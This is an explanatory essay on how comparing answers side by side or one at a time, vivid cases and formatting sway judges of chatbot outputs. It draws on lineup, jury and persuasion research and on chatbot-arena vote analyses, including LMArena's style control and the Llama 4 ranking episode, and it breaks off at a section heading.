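Police can show an eyewitness a lineup in either mode. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees the suspect alongside several people the police know are innocent. In a sequential lineup, the witness sees the same people one at a time and says yes or no to each. Supporters of the sequential method argue that a witness who sees everyone at once tends to pick whoever looks most like the culprit, even when the culprit isn't there.

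Witnesses tend to pick fewer suspects from sequential lineups, both innocent and guilty, and researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is worthwhile. A higher ratio of guilty to innocent picks doesn't by itself show that witnesses have become more accurate, because greater caution alone can raise it. Suppose that 50% of witnesses pick the suspect when the suspect is guilty and 20% when the suspect is innocent, a ratio of 2.5 to 1. If witnesses became more cautious but no better at recognising the culprit, those figures might fall to 38% and 13%, a ratio of about 3 to 1. These figures are invented, but a standard model of recognition memory produces this pattern.

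Critics of sequential lineups therefore use witnesses' reported confidence to compare the two methods at equal levels of caution. Several such comparisons have favoured simultaneous lineups. Supporters of the sequential method object that this analysis doesn't measure accuracy properly, because a procedure scores better when mistaken witnesses happen to pick one of the known innocents.

A company could face the same puzzle with safety reviews. If reviewers who see responses one at a time flag fewer harmless ones, the company should check whether they also flag fewer harmful ones before concluding that the reviewers are more accurate.

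### Scores and choices for chatbot answers

The study in which Bansal and colleagues found conflicts between scores and pairwise choices dates from 2023, when the models were far weaker than today's. Thirteen crowdworkers gave the scores, from 1 to 7, and thirteen others made the choices, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then converted the scores into preferences, so that an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two methods gave different verdicts on 59.4% of 500 pairs. (The paper's text puts the figure at 58%, but according to its tables that was the result for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same tasks.)

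Ties explain much of this disagreement. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a preference. The two methods gave opposite preferences in only the 14.2% of pairs mentioned earlier. Scores also tie easily. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement between people, they rounded the average of three people's scores to a whole number. If they did the same here, answers averaging 4.7 and 5.3 would both count as a 5.

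Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of the rest. When the researchers compared one person's pairwise choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%. They counted half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, agreement between the scores and the choices was

40.6% + 45.0% / 2 = 63.1%.

So changing the method produced no more disagreement than changing the person. A real effect of the method could still be hidden in the data, because the 63.1% compares the combined verdicts of two groups of three, which should be steadier than one person's. But 63.1% is low in any case, since two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same proportions of ties and preferences would agree about 56% of the time.

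Having a second group repeat the scoring would have shown how often scores contradict other scores. Without that comparison, the 59.4% figure shows that labels of this kind are unreliable, but not how much of the unreliability comes from whether people judged answers side by side or one at a time. Bansal and colleagues found that the figure hardly changed when they picked a different three people out of four, but a figure produced by noise can be just as stable.

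They also tried scoring both answers from 1 to 7 while seeing them together. As in the dictionary experiment, the scale stayed the same and the only change was whether the answers were seen together or separately. Preferences based on these scores differed from those based on separate scores in 58% of 500 pairs. Again, there is no comparison with how often two rounds of separate scoring would have differed.

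Judges' explanations suggest that they sometimes looked for different things when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time. In one case, judges who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while judges who scored the denser answer on its own marked it down for being dense. The paper's abstract describes a case where density had the opposite effect, so we can't infer a general rule from such cases.

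The choice of mode also affected which training method seemed to work better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its pairwise choices. The small model Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new questions. For each question, each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, and people judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

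| How people judged the answers | Gain from the reward model trained on scores | Gain from the reward model trained on choices |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Separate scores | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

The gains are increases in the win rate over a randomly chosen Alpaca answer. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the model trained with the same kind of feedback. The first row fits that conclusion well, but the difference in the second row is only 0.7 points, which is well within chance for 553 questions. A more cautious reading is that people favoured the model trained on choices when they compared answers, but saw no clear difference when they scored them separately.

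### The pair that happens to appear

In joint evaluation, the verdict also depends on which two answers the judge sees. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same two models will produce a different pair the next time. In *Compare without Despair*, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024) had people compare two models' summaries of 100 news articles, with five different pairs of summaries for each article. People picked the same model in all five pairs for only 46% of the articles.

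This result is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose a judge has a strong preference for model A's summaries and chooses them in 85% of pairs. Ignoring the "no preference" option that the judges had, the chance of choosing A five times in a row is 0.85⁵, or about 44%. A test with hundreds of articles could still identify the better model, even with one pair per article, but a single pair can't show which model is better at summarising that particular article.

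The problem is smaller when the label is used to train a reward model, because it only has to be right about the two texts the judge read. The problem grows when someone uses the label to compare the models that produced those texts.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a measure of how far a given question lets judges tell two models apart:

separability = max(similarity within A, similarity within B) − similarity between A and B.

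Each similarity is an average over several answers to the same question. If A's answers have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, B's have 0.7, and A's answers have a similarity of 0.5 to B's, separability is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If the similarity between A's and B's answers is 0.85 instead, separability falls to 0.05, and a judge's preference will depend heavily on which pair of answers they see. Ghosh and colleagues found that people chose more consistently when separability was high.

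Using only questions with high separability would make a test more efficient but would also change what it measures. If two models answer most of users' questions almost identically, users have little reason to prefer either, and a test that leaves out those questions would exaggerate the difference between the models.

### Irrelevant differences and automated judges

Judging answers side by side makes differences easier to see, including differences that don't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with four automated judges, all older open-weight Llama and Qwen models. After the judges evaluated pairs of chatbot answers, another model rewrote the losing answer to sound more confident, wordy or flattering, and the judges evaluated the answers again. The rewritten answer became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges chose between the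 two answers, and in about 9% when they scored each answer separately.

In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them. When the judges scored answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs. In pairwise comparisons, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt offered that option.

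These results are compatible with Hsee's, in which comparison drew people's attention to an important difference between the dictionaries. The answers in the formatting test were equally good, so a judge who felt obliged to choose had only irrelevant differences to go on.

Tripathi and colleagues conclude that separate scores are more robust and reflect quality better. The low rate of changed verdicts is weak evidence that they reflect quality better, because an automated judge that gave every answer a 6 would never change its verdict. The rewriting model may also have corrected some faults while changing the tone, so some of the changed verdicts may have been deserved. The study tested no human judges, so it can't show whether people would be as easily distracted.

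### Choosing a mode

Companies often collect labels on pairs of answers, while users usually read only one. Hsee illustrated the same mismatch with a novelist who has written two versions of a book and asks a critic which to publish. Even a critic with exactly the readers' tastes might choose the wrong one, because a difference that stands out to someone comparing both versions may not matter to someone who reads only one.

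Some evidence supports this worry. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues repeated two experiments in which people predicted how happy various events would make them. People who considered several outcomes together, such as selling 80, 160 or 240 copies of a book, expected larger differences in happiness than people who considered only one. This did not happen when the outcomes differed in kind rather than amount. FORRT's *Distinction Bias* records the replication as mixed. By analogy, judges who compare an answer containing six examples with one containing nine may give too much weight to the extra three.

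On this view, separate evaluation should better predict how much users will enjoy an answer. But enjoyment is not always the aim. The tenant who reads answer B will be happy with it until the landlord bills them for a duty it left out. In Hsee's terms, joint evaluation is better at revealing which option is objectively superior, and users benefit from getting that option even when they can't recognize it themselves.

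Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote the jury study, argues in *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* that neither mode is reliable and that the right choice depends on the goal. People who judge one option at a time may ignore an important attribute because they can't tell what counts as good on it. People who compare options may give too much weight to an attribute because the options happen to differ on it. For a chatbot, this suggests having judges compare answers for completeness and accuracy, and asking people who have seen only one answer whether its tone and length suited them.

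Sunstein also warns that others can manipulate people in both joint and separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the obvious method is to choose what an option is compared with. When Sunstein and colleagues considered showing juries other cases for comparison, they objected that lawyers could pick cases that would push awards up or down. A developer who wants a new model's answers to look complete can likewise compare them with answers that leave a lot out.

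Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options* describes six experiments in which people found products they already considered better than average less attractive when they judged them side by side. A panel that approves models might therefore be stricter with a good model when it sees another good model next to it, even if the comparison is fair and the model's risks are the same either way.

The two modes are also less distinct in practice than in the experiments. Hsee and colleagues describe them as ends of a continuum, because someone who sees options one after another may remember the earlier ones. A judge on the hundredth answer of the day can compare it with many others. A user who has tried three other chatbots can also make comparisons, so that user's experience is a little more like the judge's than the example of the novelist's readers suggests.

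## Vivid cases against statistics

Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot on 10,000 conversations, and in one of them the bot tells a father to give his baby an adult dose of a painkiller. The company shows its reviewers both the failure rate, 1 in 10,000, and the transcript. The transcript could sway the reviewers in three ways, which people often conflate as "vividness".

Vivid wording or imagery changes how facts come across without changing the facts. A reviewer who reads about a crying baby and a panicking father may pay closer attention, and remember the case longer, than one who reads "dose exceeded limit for age".

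Even a plainly described case can mislead people when they weigh it against a base rate, which is how often something happens overall. A reviewer who knows of one failure in 10,000 chatbot conversations may give it more weight than the 9,999 without one, and so overestimate how often the chatbot fails.

Emotional content may leave the reviewer frightened, angry or disgusted. That feeling could then affect the reviewer's answers to questions unrelated to the case, such as whether the company ran its other tests properly.

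A line in an error log is a single case with no imagery and little emotion, while an animated chart can make a failure rate vivid. Many experiments compare a single case with a statistic but also change the imagery and emotion, so they can't show which of the three mattered.

### An effect that was hard to find

In 1982, the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence on whether vivid messages persuade people better than dull ones, as advertisers and health campaigners have long assumed. They called the vividness effect "elusive" and judged it "weak if existent at all". They attributed the experiments' repeated failure to show it mainly to the many loosely defined ways in which researchers had tried to make messages vivid.

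In two 1988 experiments by Rebecca Collins and colleagues, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive, but the messages didn't change their attitudes any more than dull ones did. This may explain why it seemed obvious that vividness persuades. Someone who picks the most dramatic transcript to show a panel may likewise overestimate how much it will sway them.

In *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, Blondé and Girandola (2016) combined 43 experiments with a total of 7,575 participants. Each experiment compared a vivid message with a duller one and measured people's attitudes, their intention to do what the message recommended, or both.

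| Experiments included | Average effect on attitudes (d) | Average effect on intentions (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Without small samples | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Without outliers | 0.17 | 0.22 |

Across all the experiments, the average person who saw the vivid message ended up more favourable than about 62% of those who saw the dull one. Blondé and Girandola say that removing outliers left their findings unchanged, but the removal cut both average effects by more than 40%. Even the lower figures may be too high, because the team had to drop experiments that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages, and 30 of the 57 eligible articles lacked either a full text or usable data. Their test for publication bias narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07 and 0.09), which is only weak evidence against such bias.

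Vividness had a larger effect in experiments where people remembered more of the message, although only eight experiments on attitudes measured recall. It also changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant, such as a product for sale, than when it was unpleasant, such as a disease. If that pattern is general, vividness may not have a large effect in reports of AI failures, which are also unpleasant. Personal testimonies seemed to influence intentions more than other kinds of vivid material, but that comparison rests on five experiments.

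Vivid details can also make a message less persuasive. In one experiment with 171 students, those who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than those who heard an abstract version (d = −0.46). The experimenters thought the colourful details had distracted listeners from the argument. A reviewer could similarly remember the crying baby and miss that the bot misread the baby's weight.

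Three of the experiments compared a story or anecdote directly with statistics, and their results varied widely. The story had a very large advantage in one (d = 2.22), almost none in another (0.12) and a slight disadvantage in the third (−0.08). These experiments compared one kind of message with the other, whereas a safety reviewer sees a case and a rate together, and the two may support opposite conclusions.

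This inconsistency is typical of persuasion research. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing a message, such as whether to tell a story. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10, or a d of about 0.2. They also calculated prediction intervals, which show where the effect in a new, similar study is likely to fall, whereas confidence intervals show only how precisely researchers know the average. The prediction intervals included both positive and negative values, even when they looked only at particular conditions. Blondé and Girandola's figures for attitudes imply, very roughly, an interval from −0.4 to 1.0, so the next vivid message could easily persuade less than a dull version of it.

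O'Keefe and Hoeken point out that two versions may both persuade people very well even when one is only slightly more persuasive than the other. For example, a plain account of the overdose might alarm reviewers about as much as a dramatic one.

### Photographs in a murder trial

Jury studies can separate the effects of wording and imagery more cleanly, because every participant can read the same trial. In *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) had mock jurors consider the case of a man accused of murdering his wife. Some read gruesome descriptions of her wounds and others read milder ones. Within each group, some saw no photographs, some saw neutral ones and some saw gruesome ones.

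The gruesome wording changed neither the jurors' emotions nor the conviction rate, but the photographs made a large difference. The 102 participants were all psychology students, and the published rates are consistent with three equal groups of 34.

| Photographs shown | Conviction rate | Convictions, if the groups were equal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| Neutral | 38.2% | 13 of 34 |
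| Gruesome | 41.2% | 14 of 34 |

On these figures, neutral photographs added ten convictions and gruesomeness added one more, so most of the effect came from showing photographs at all. The university's press release, *Grisly court evidence makes juries more likely to convict* (2007), said that gruesome evidence made jurors up to five times more likely to convict. That figure overstates the effect of gruesomeness because it compares gruesome photographs with no photographs. Neutral photographs had almost the same effect.

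Neutral pictures may have made the crime seem more real, or made the prosecution's case look better documented. The conviction rates don't distinguish between these explanations or rule out an effect of gruesomeness. The groups were so small that the true difference between gruesome and neutral photographs could be anywhere from about 20 percentage points in one direction to 26 in the other. Seeing the gruesome photographs did make jurors angrier at the defendant than seeing none.

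In a 2018 meta-analysis by Rebecca Grady and colleagues, too, the presence of pictures seems to matter more than their gruesomeness, which seems to matter a little. Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025) report in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* that Grady's team found guilty verdicts were slightly more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones. The difference was larger when the comparison group saw no pictures.

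In an earlier experiment, from 2004, Bright and Goodman-Delahunty reported that gruesome descriptions affected verdicts. Of the students who read that the victim had been tortured for over half an hour, 34.4% convicted her estranged husband, compared with 13.9% of those who read that she had been stabbed in the chest. But the two descriptions differed in their facts as well as their wording. Reed (2007), in *The grim power of grim evidence*, notes that a stranger might plausibly have stabbed her, whereas prolonged torture could suggest an enraged husband. The students may therefore have treated the torture as evidence of the husband's guilt.

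The later experiment raises the possibility that a screenshot of a conversation would sway reviewers of AI outputs even when it looks harmless and adds nothing to the written account. The earlier experiment is a warning that, in any test of this, a more alarming version of a transcript has to describe the same failure as the milder one. Otherwise, reviewers may be right to judge it more harshly.

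### Disgust, anger and colour

Showing a photograph in black and white is another way to reduce its emotional force while keeping most of its information. The Jury Expert describes two experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which people who saw colour photographs favoured harsher penalties than people who saw the same pictures in black and white.

CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarises experiments in which Jessica Salerno tested this with larger samples of 193 and 354 people. Everyone read about a murder victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs, and some also saw gruesome ones. Gruesome photographs in colour increased disgust and, through it, convictions, but black-and-white versions did not. The direct comparison between colour and black and white was only marginally significant in the second experiment,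 so it is less certain that removing the colour helps.

The second experiment also varied the strength of the defence. A strong defence normally made mock jurors less likely to convict, but it had much less influence on those who had seen gruesome photographs. The photographs had this effect mainly on people who tend to notice their own bodily sensations, and black-and-white photographs had it too.

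The clearest example of emotion spreading to unrelated questions comes from a civil case. In *The Impact Of Gruesome Photographs On Mock Jurors' Emotional Responses* (2020), Salerno and Phalen had 211 people read about a driver who lost his leg when a guardrail pierced his car. Both sides agreed about the injury but disagreed about whether the manufacturer had knowingly made an unsafe guardrail to save money, a question that a photograph of the severed leg could not help settle. All participants read a description of the injury, and some also saw the photograph.

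People who saw the photograph reported more disgust. Those who felt more disgusted agreed more with the driver's arguments about matters other than the injury, agreed less with the company's, and were more likely to find the company liable. The photograph did not change the damages they awarded, although the extent of an injury is relevant to damages. Whether the photograph was in colour made no difference this time.

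Salerno and Phalen could randomize who saw the photograph but not who felt disgusted, so their evidence that the photograph caused disgust is stronger than their evidence that disgust changed verdicts. People who already blamed the company may have reported more disgust because they blamed it.

Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine studies that tested whether emotions explain the effect of gruesome evidence. Disgust seemed to explain part of the effect, but fear did not. Most of the studies did not support anger or sadness as explanations, although Bright and Goodman-Delahunty had pointed to anger. These distinctions are tentative because most of the studies had fewer than 50 people per condition.

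Some experiments have found no effect on verdicts. Nemeth (2002), in *The impact of gruesome evidence on mock juror decision making*, tried to replicate a 1997 study in which gruesome photographs had nearly doubled convictions. Neither photographs nor testimony changed verdicts or sentences, but participants hadn't noticed that some versions were more gruesome than others, so the experiment was a poor test of gruesomeness. In a second experiment, gruesome photographs had no effect on verdicts, but people who saw the more gruesome ones chose the death penalty more often.

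Victim impact statements, in which victims or relatives describe what a crime has done to them, are another source of emotion in court. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* cites a review in which 17 of 24 experiments on the death penalty found no effect. Five of the seven experiments on other sentences found that the statements led to harsher punishment. Counts like these can hide a real effect if many of the experiments were small, but they suggest that moving testimony doesn't reliably change decisions.

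### Probative value and unfair prejudice

US federal courts have a test for evidence that is informative but may also provoke an emotional decision. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as unfair prejudice, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its probative value. Probative value is how far the evidence helps to prove or disprove a disputed fact. The official notes to the rule define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", which is often an emotional one.

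The word "substantially" makes the rule favour letting the jury see the evidence. A judge cannot use the rule to exclude a photograph whose probative value and danger are about equal.

An emotional reaction does not by itself count as unfair prejudice. Bandes and Salerno (2015), in *Emotion, Proof and Prejudice*, reject the common assumption that emotion is opposed to reason, but argue that it can distort judgment in subtler ways than courts recognise. A photograph of many wounds may horrify jurors and also show them that the death was not an accident. Striking images can also help people understand evidence. Errickson, Fawcett and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of different imaging techniques for the visualisation of evidence*, showed 91 mock jurors evidence as photographs, 3D images or a 3D-printed model, and found that 3D imaging improved their understanding of technical language.

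A picture's value as evidence depends largely on what it adds to the other evidence. Salerno and Phalen describe an Alabama case in which an injured man submitted photographs of a construction crane stained with his blood. The company argued that a photograph without the blood would have shown the crane's condition just as well. The court allowed the pictures because they were relevant to damages.

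The same vivid details can thus help answer one question and distract from another. The transcript of the overdose is excellent evidence that the chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose, and it may show what led to the mistake. The seriousness of the possible injury matters for a severity grade. But the transcript is very little evidence of how often the chatbot makes such mistakes, and the father's distress is no evidence of that.

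### What people remember the next day

Reviewers sometimes decide after the evidence is no longer in front of them. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann compared how long stories and statistics influence people's beliefs. On average, a statistic's influence faded by 73% within a day, while a story's faded by 32%.

If a story and a statistic each moved someone's estimate by 10 points at first, these rates would leave 6.8 points of the story's influence the next day and 2.7 points of the statistic's, so the story would have about 2.5 times as much influence. Graeber and colleagues attribute the gap to how people search their memories. People recall a story better when its content resembles whatever prompts them to remember it, and similar but irrelevant information interferes with recall.

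Memory may also help explain why the vividness effect was hard to find. Blondé and Girandola cite an experiment in which vivid information influenced judgments only after a delay. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because in another experiment photographs influenced judgments in a way that better recall did not explain.

A panel that votes three days after reading a report might therefore remember the baby but forget the 1 in 10,000 statistic. The risk should be smaller if the members can see the figures when they vote.

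### One striking failure against forty dull ones

None of these experiments tested judges of AI outputs. Mock jurors decide whether someone is guilty or liable, while a safety reviewer may have to weigh a rare, serious failure against a common, mild one. Researchers can work out how much a single case should change that reviewer's judgment and use that as a standard for whether it changed too much.

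Model A is the chatbot that recommended the overdose once in 10,000 conversations. Model B never did, but in 40 of its 10,000 conversations it told an adult to wait eight hours between doses when six would have been enough.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10,000 conversations | 1 | 40 |
| Failures to expect in a million conversations | 100 | 4,000 |
| 95% confidence interval for that number | 3 to 560 | 2,900 to 5,400 |

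Model B almost certainly fails more often. Whether it is the worse model depends on

expected harm = failure rate × average harm per failure.

At the observed rates, model A is worse if one of its failures does more than 40 times as much harm as one of model B's. An overdose that could kill a baby is easily more than 40 times as harmful as two extra hours of a headache. A reviewer who rejects model A after reading the transcript may therefore be right, provided they do so because the failure is severe and not because they think it is common. The threshold is uncertain because it is based on a single failure. If model A's true failure rate were at the top of its interval, the overdose would need to be only about 7 times as harmful for model A to be worse.

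To infer a failure rate from a transcript, reviewers need to know how it was chosen. Suppose they don't know whether a model fails in 1 or 40 of every 10,000 conversations. If they open one conversation at random and find a failure, the odds in favour of the higher rate should rise 40-fold, because a failure is 40 times as likely at that rate.

Now suppose that a colleague has searched 10,000 conversations for the worst one. With a failure rate of p, the chance of finding at least one failure is

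1 − (1 − p)^10,000.

The chance of finding a failure this way is about 63% at the lower rate and practically 100% at the higher rate, so finding one should raise the odds of the higher rate by a factor of only 1 / 0.63, or about 1.6. The two transcripts might be identical, and a reviewer who doesn't know how the company picked them can't tell how much evidence either one gives about the rate.

A single case can settle some questions. If a company claims that its safeguards make an overdose recommendation impossible, one genuine transcript of such a recommendation refutes the claim, however many other conversations were safe. Statistics can't prove that failures are impossible. If 10,000 conversations contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level.

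A single case can also matter far more than its rate suggests when someone can reproduce it. The figure of 1 in 10,000 describes the mix of conversations in the test. An attacker who finds a prompt that produces dangerous advice can send it again and again. If the prompt works in 30 of 50 repeat trials, its success rate is about 60%, whatever the average across the test. Even if it fails in all 50, its true success rate could be as high as about 6%, which is hundreds of times the rate in the original test.

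## Length, formatting and confident tone

Two chatbots can give the same advice on descaling a kettle, one in a plain paragraph and the other in a numbered list with bold headings and a cheerful opening line. Much of the evidence on whether such differences sway people comes from arenas, which are websites where members of the public compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Arenas collect huge numbers of votes from real use, but nobody assigns the presentation at random, so only experiments can show whether presentation itself changes people's verdicts.

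### What voters see and what researchers measure

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in October 2024. A user types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The user can continue the conversation with both models, then picks a winner or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names.

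The team's analysis of formatting covers 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models and leaves out ties. They counted the headings, list items, bold passages, code blocks and emoji in each answer, and measured its length in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. They also measured readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. To measure variety, they calculated the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words and averaged it over the answer, because the share for a whole answer falls automatically as the answer gets longer.

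In 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote. The team measured only the text visible when the user voted, because later text couldn't have influenced the choice.

To relate these measurements to the votes, they added a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σγ_f Δf)

As in the basic formula, β_A and β_B are the two models' scores, and σ turns the total into a probability. Δf is the difference between the two answers on one feature f, such as the number of bold passages, measured in standard deviations. γ_f measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning, and Σ adds up the contributions of all the features. With this adjustment, called style control, the β scores describe how well each model does after accounting for the measured differences in style.

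Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes. The basic formula gives a gap of 0.41 between their scores. If A's answers typically have one standard deviation more bold type than B's, and γ for bold is 0.17, the style term accounts for 0.17 of that gap. Style control ranks A using the remaining 0.24, which corresponds to a win rate of about 56%.

### Bold type, length and vocabulary

The table shows how an answer's odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) change when it has one standard deviation more of a feature than the other answer.

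| Feature | Tested alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These effects on any single vote are modest. In an otherwise even contest, 19% higher odds would give the bolder answer a 54% chance of winning, and 11% higher odds would give it a 53% chance. Even the full model predicted the winner correctly in only 64% of the votes the team had fitted it to, so most of what decides a vote is outside the model. The last column uses 127,092 votes because some answers lacked a language measurement.

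The figures shrink from left to right because the features tend to occur together. Long answers have more lists, and answers with lists have more bold type. A feature tested alone also gets credit for the features that usually come with it. If every answer with headings also had bold type, no number of votes could show which of the two people liked. In the real data the features overlap only partly, so the formula can divide the credit between them, but the division depends on which other features the formula includes. The small figure for lists therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to lists.

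Zilinskas and colleagues identify bold type and vocabulary variety as the most stable associations. Vocabulary variety is only partly a matter of presentation, though, since an answer with many specific details will also use a wider range of words.

Length mattered much more among short answers than long ones. For answers shorter than the median of about 690 tokens, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% for longer answers. Perhaps an extra paragraph often adds something missing from a short answer but adds less to a long one that already covers the main points.

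An answer's position on the screen made no detectable difference. Model A won 49.94% of the votes, and even a half-point preference for one side should have been visible with this many votes. Some voters could still favour the left and others the right.

Bold type was also less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. In the full model, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several, while the figure for vocabulary variety barely changed. One explanation is that bold type helps people find the main points when they have little else to judge by. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

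### Why the votes can't show that bold type wins

Refusals are usually short and have no headings. If one chatbot refuses a reasonable request and another answers it with a formatted list, the formatted answer will probably win, and it should. A large collection of votes contains many such cases, in which the answers differ in both style and quality for reasons the team didn't measure.

Some of this overlap comes from the models themselves. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), each model has distinctive formatting habits. Claude wrote many answers without bold type or headings, while ChatGPT used more elaborate layouts. In the French data, models that formatted more tended to have higher ratings (correlation 0.60). Their formatting may have won them votes, or stronger models may organise their answers better.

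Including a score for every model controls for stable differences between models. Without those scores, the figure for bold type would have been 29.1% instead of 11.0%. But the same model may use more bold type on questions that need more explanation, or less on questions it can't answer correctly, and the scores can't correct for that.

Controlling for length can also lower the score of a model whose answers are long because they are complete. An answer that lists all of a tenant's duties is longer than one that lists half of them, and people who prefer it are probably right, but style control treats part of its advantage as an effect of length.

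Length isn't a reliable sign of quality either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical questions and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, but that preference was associated with worse results on safety criteria. A formula based only on token count can't distinguish a length difference caused by a missing warning from one caused by padding.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested automated judges' preferences for padding and for completeness separately. Given a short answer and a longer version whose added text was mostly filler, three of five models tended to prefer the longer version, one was close to neutral and one leaned slightly towards the shorter. Given a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length, all five chose the complete one in at least 88% of pairs. A preference for longer answers can therefore combine a sensible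 preference for completeness with a bias towards padding, and the balance varies between judges.

### What the adjustment does to a ranking

Adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Small changes in the odds can move models this far when many have similar scores.

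The arena's website lets visitors switch style control on and off. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first, and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. These changes are not independent evidence that the adjustment works, even for someone who already believed GPT-5.3 was the better model.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't rely on people's votes, covering areas such as science, mathematics and programming. Adjusting for formatting slightly reduced the ranking's agreement with all seven. It should have increased agreement if voters were rewarding formatting at the expense of ability. For the broadest benchmark, which covered 38 of the models, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment.

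None of the differences between the raw and formatting-adjusted rankings was statistically clear. The broadest benchmark had no matching result for GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so we can't use it to tell whether their large moves were corrections. The results don't support the claim that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, though they don't show that the raw ranking is better either. Benchmarks are also an imperfect standard, because a model can excel at mathematics and still write a confusing letter.

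### Style control at LMArena and the Llama 4 episode

The French team's method came from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, which introduced it in August 2024. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the arena's organisers asked why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than anecdotal experience suggested it should. They added length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the ranking formula. With these included, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to 11th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

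Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. When the team left length out, the formatting coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111, which is another sign of how much the features overlap.

Bold type had a larger estimated effect than length in the French data, but the two studies measured features differently. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total, so a gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts as large and a gap between 500 and 520 as almost none. Zilinskas and colleagues used plain differences, which treat both gaps the same. If length matters mainly between short answers, as it did in the French data, plain differences will make it look less important. The users, languages and models differed too.

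LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis might not separate the effects of style from those of substance. For example, step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer and may also make it better.

In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the version Meta released to the public lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, including users' questions and votes. The model's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's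 Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". According to AiNews, LMArena changed its policy and tested the public version, which ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

This episode is good evidence that a developer can gain many places by tuning a model for voters, but weaker evidence about formatting, because the two versions may have differed in content as well as presentation. It also showed that the original style control had no term for emoji or enthusiasm. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe an extended version that adds the number of emoji and how positive an answer sounds. Arena, as the site is now called, cautions that this analysis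 is also observational, and that better answers may tend to sound more positive.

### The same content with and without markdown

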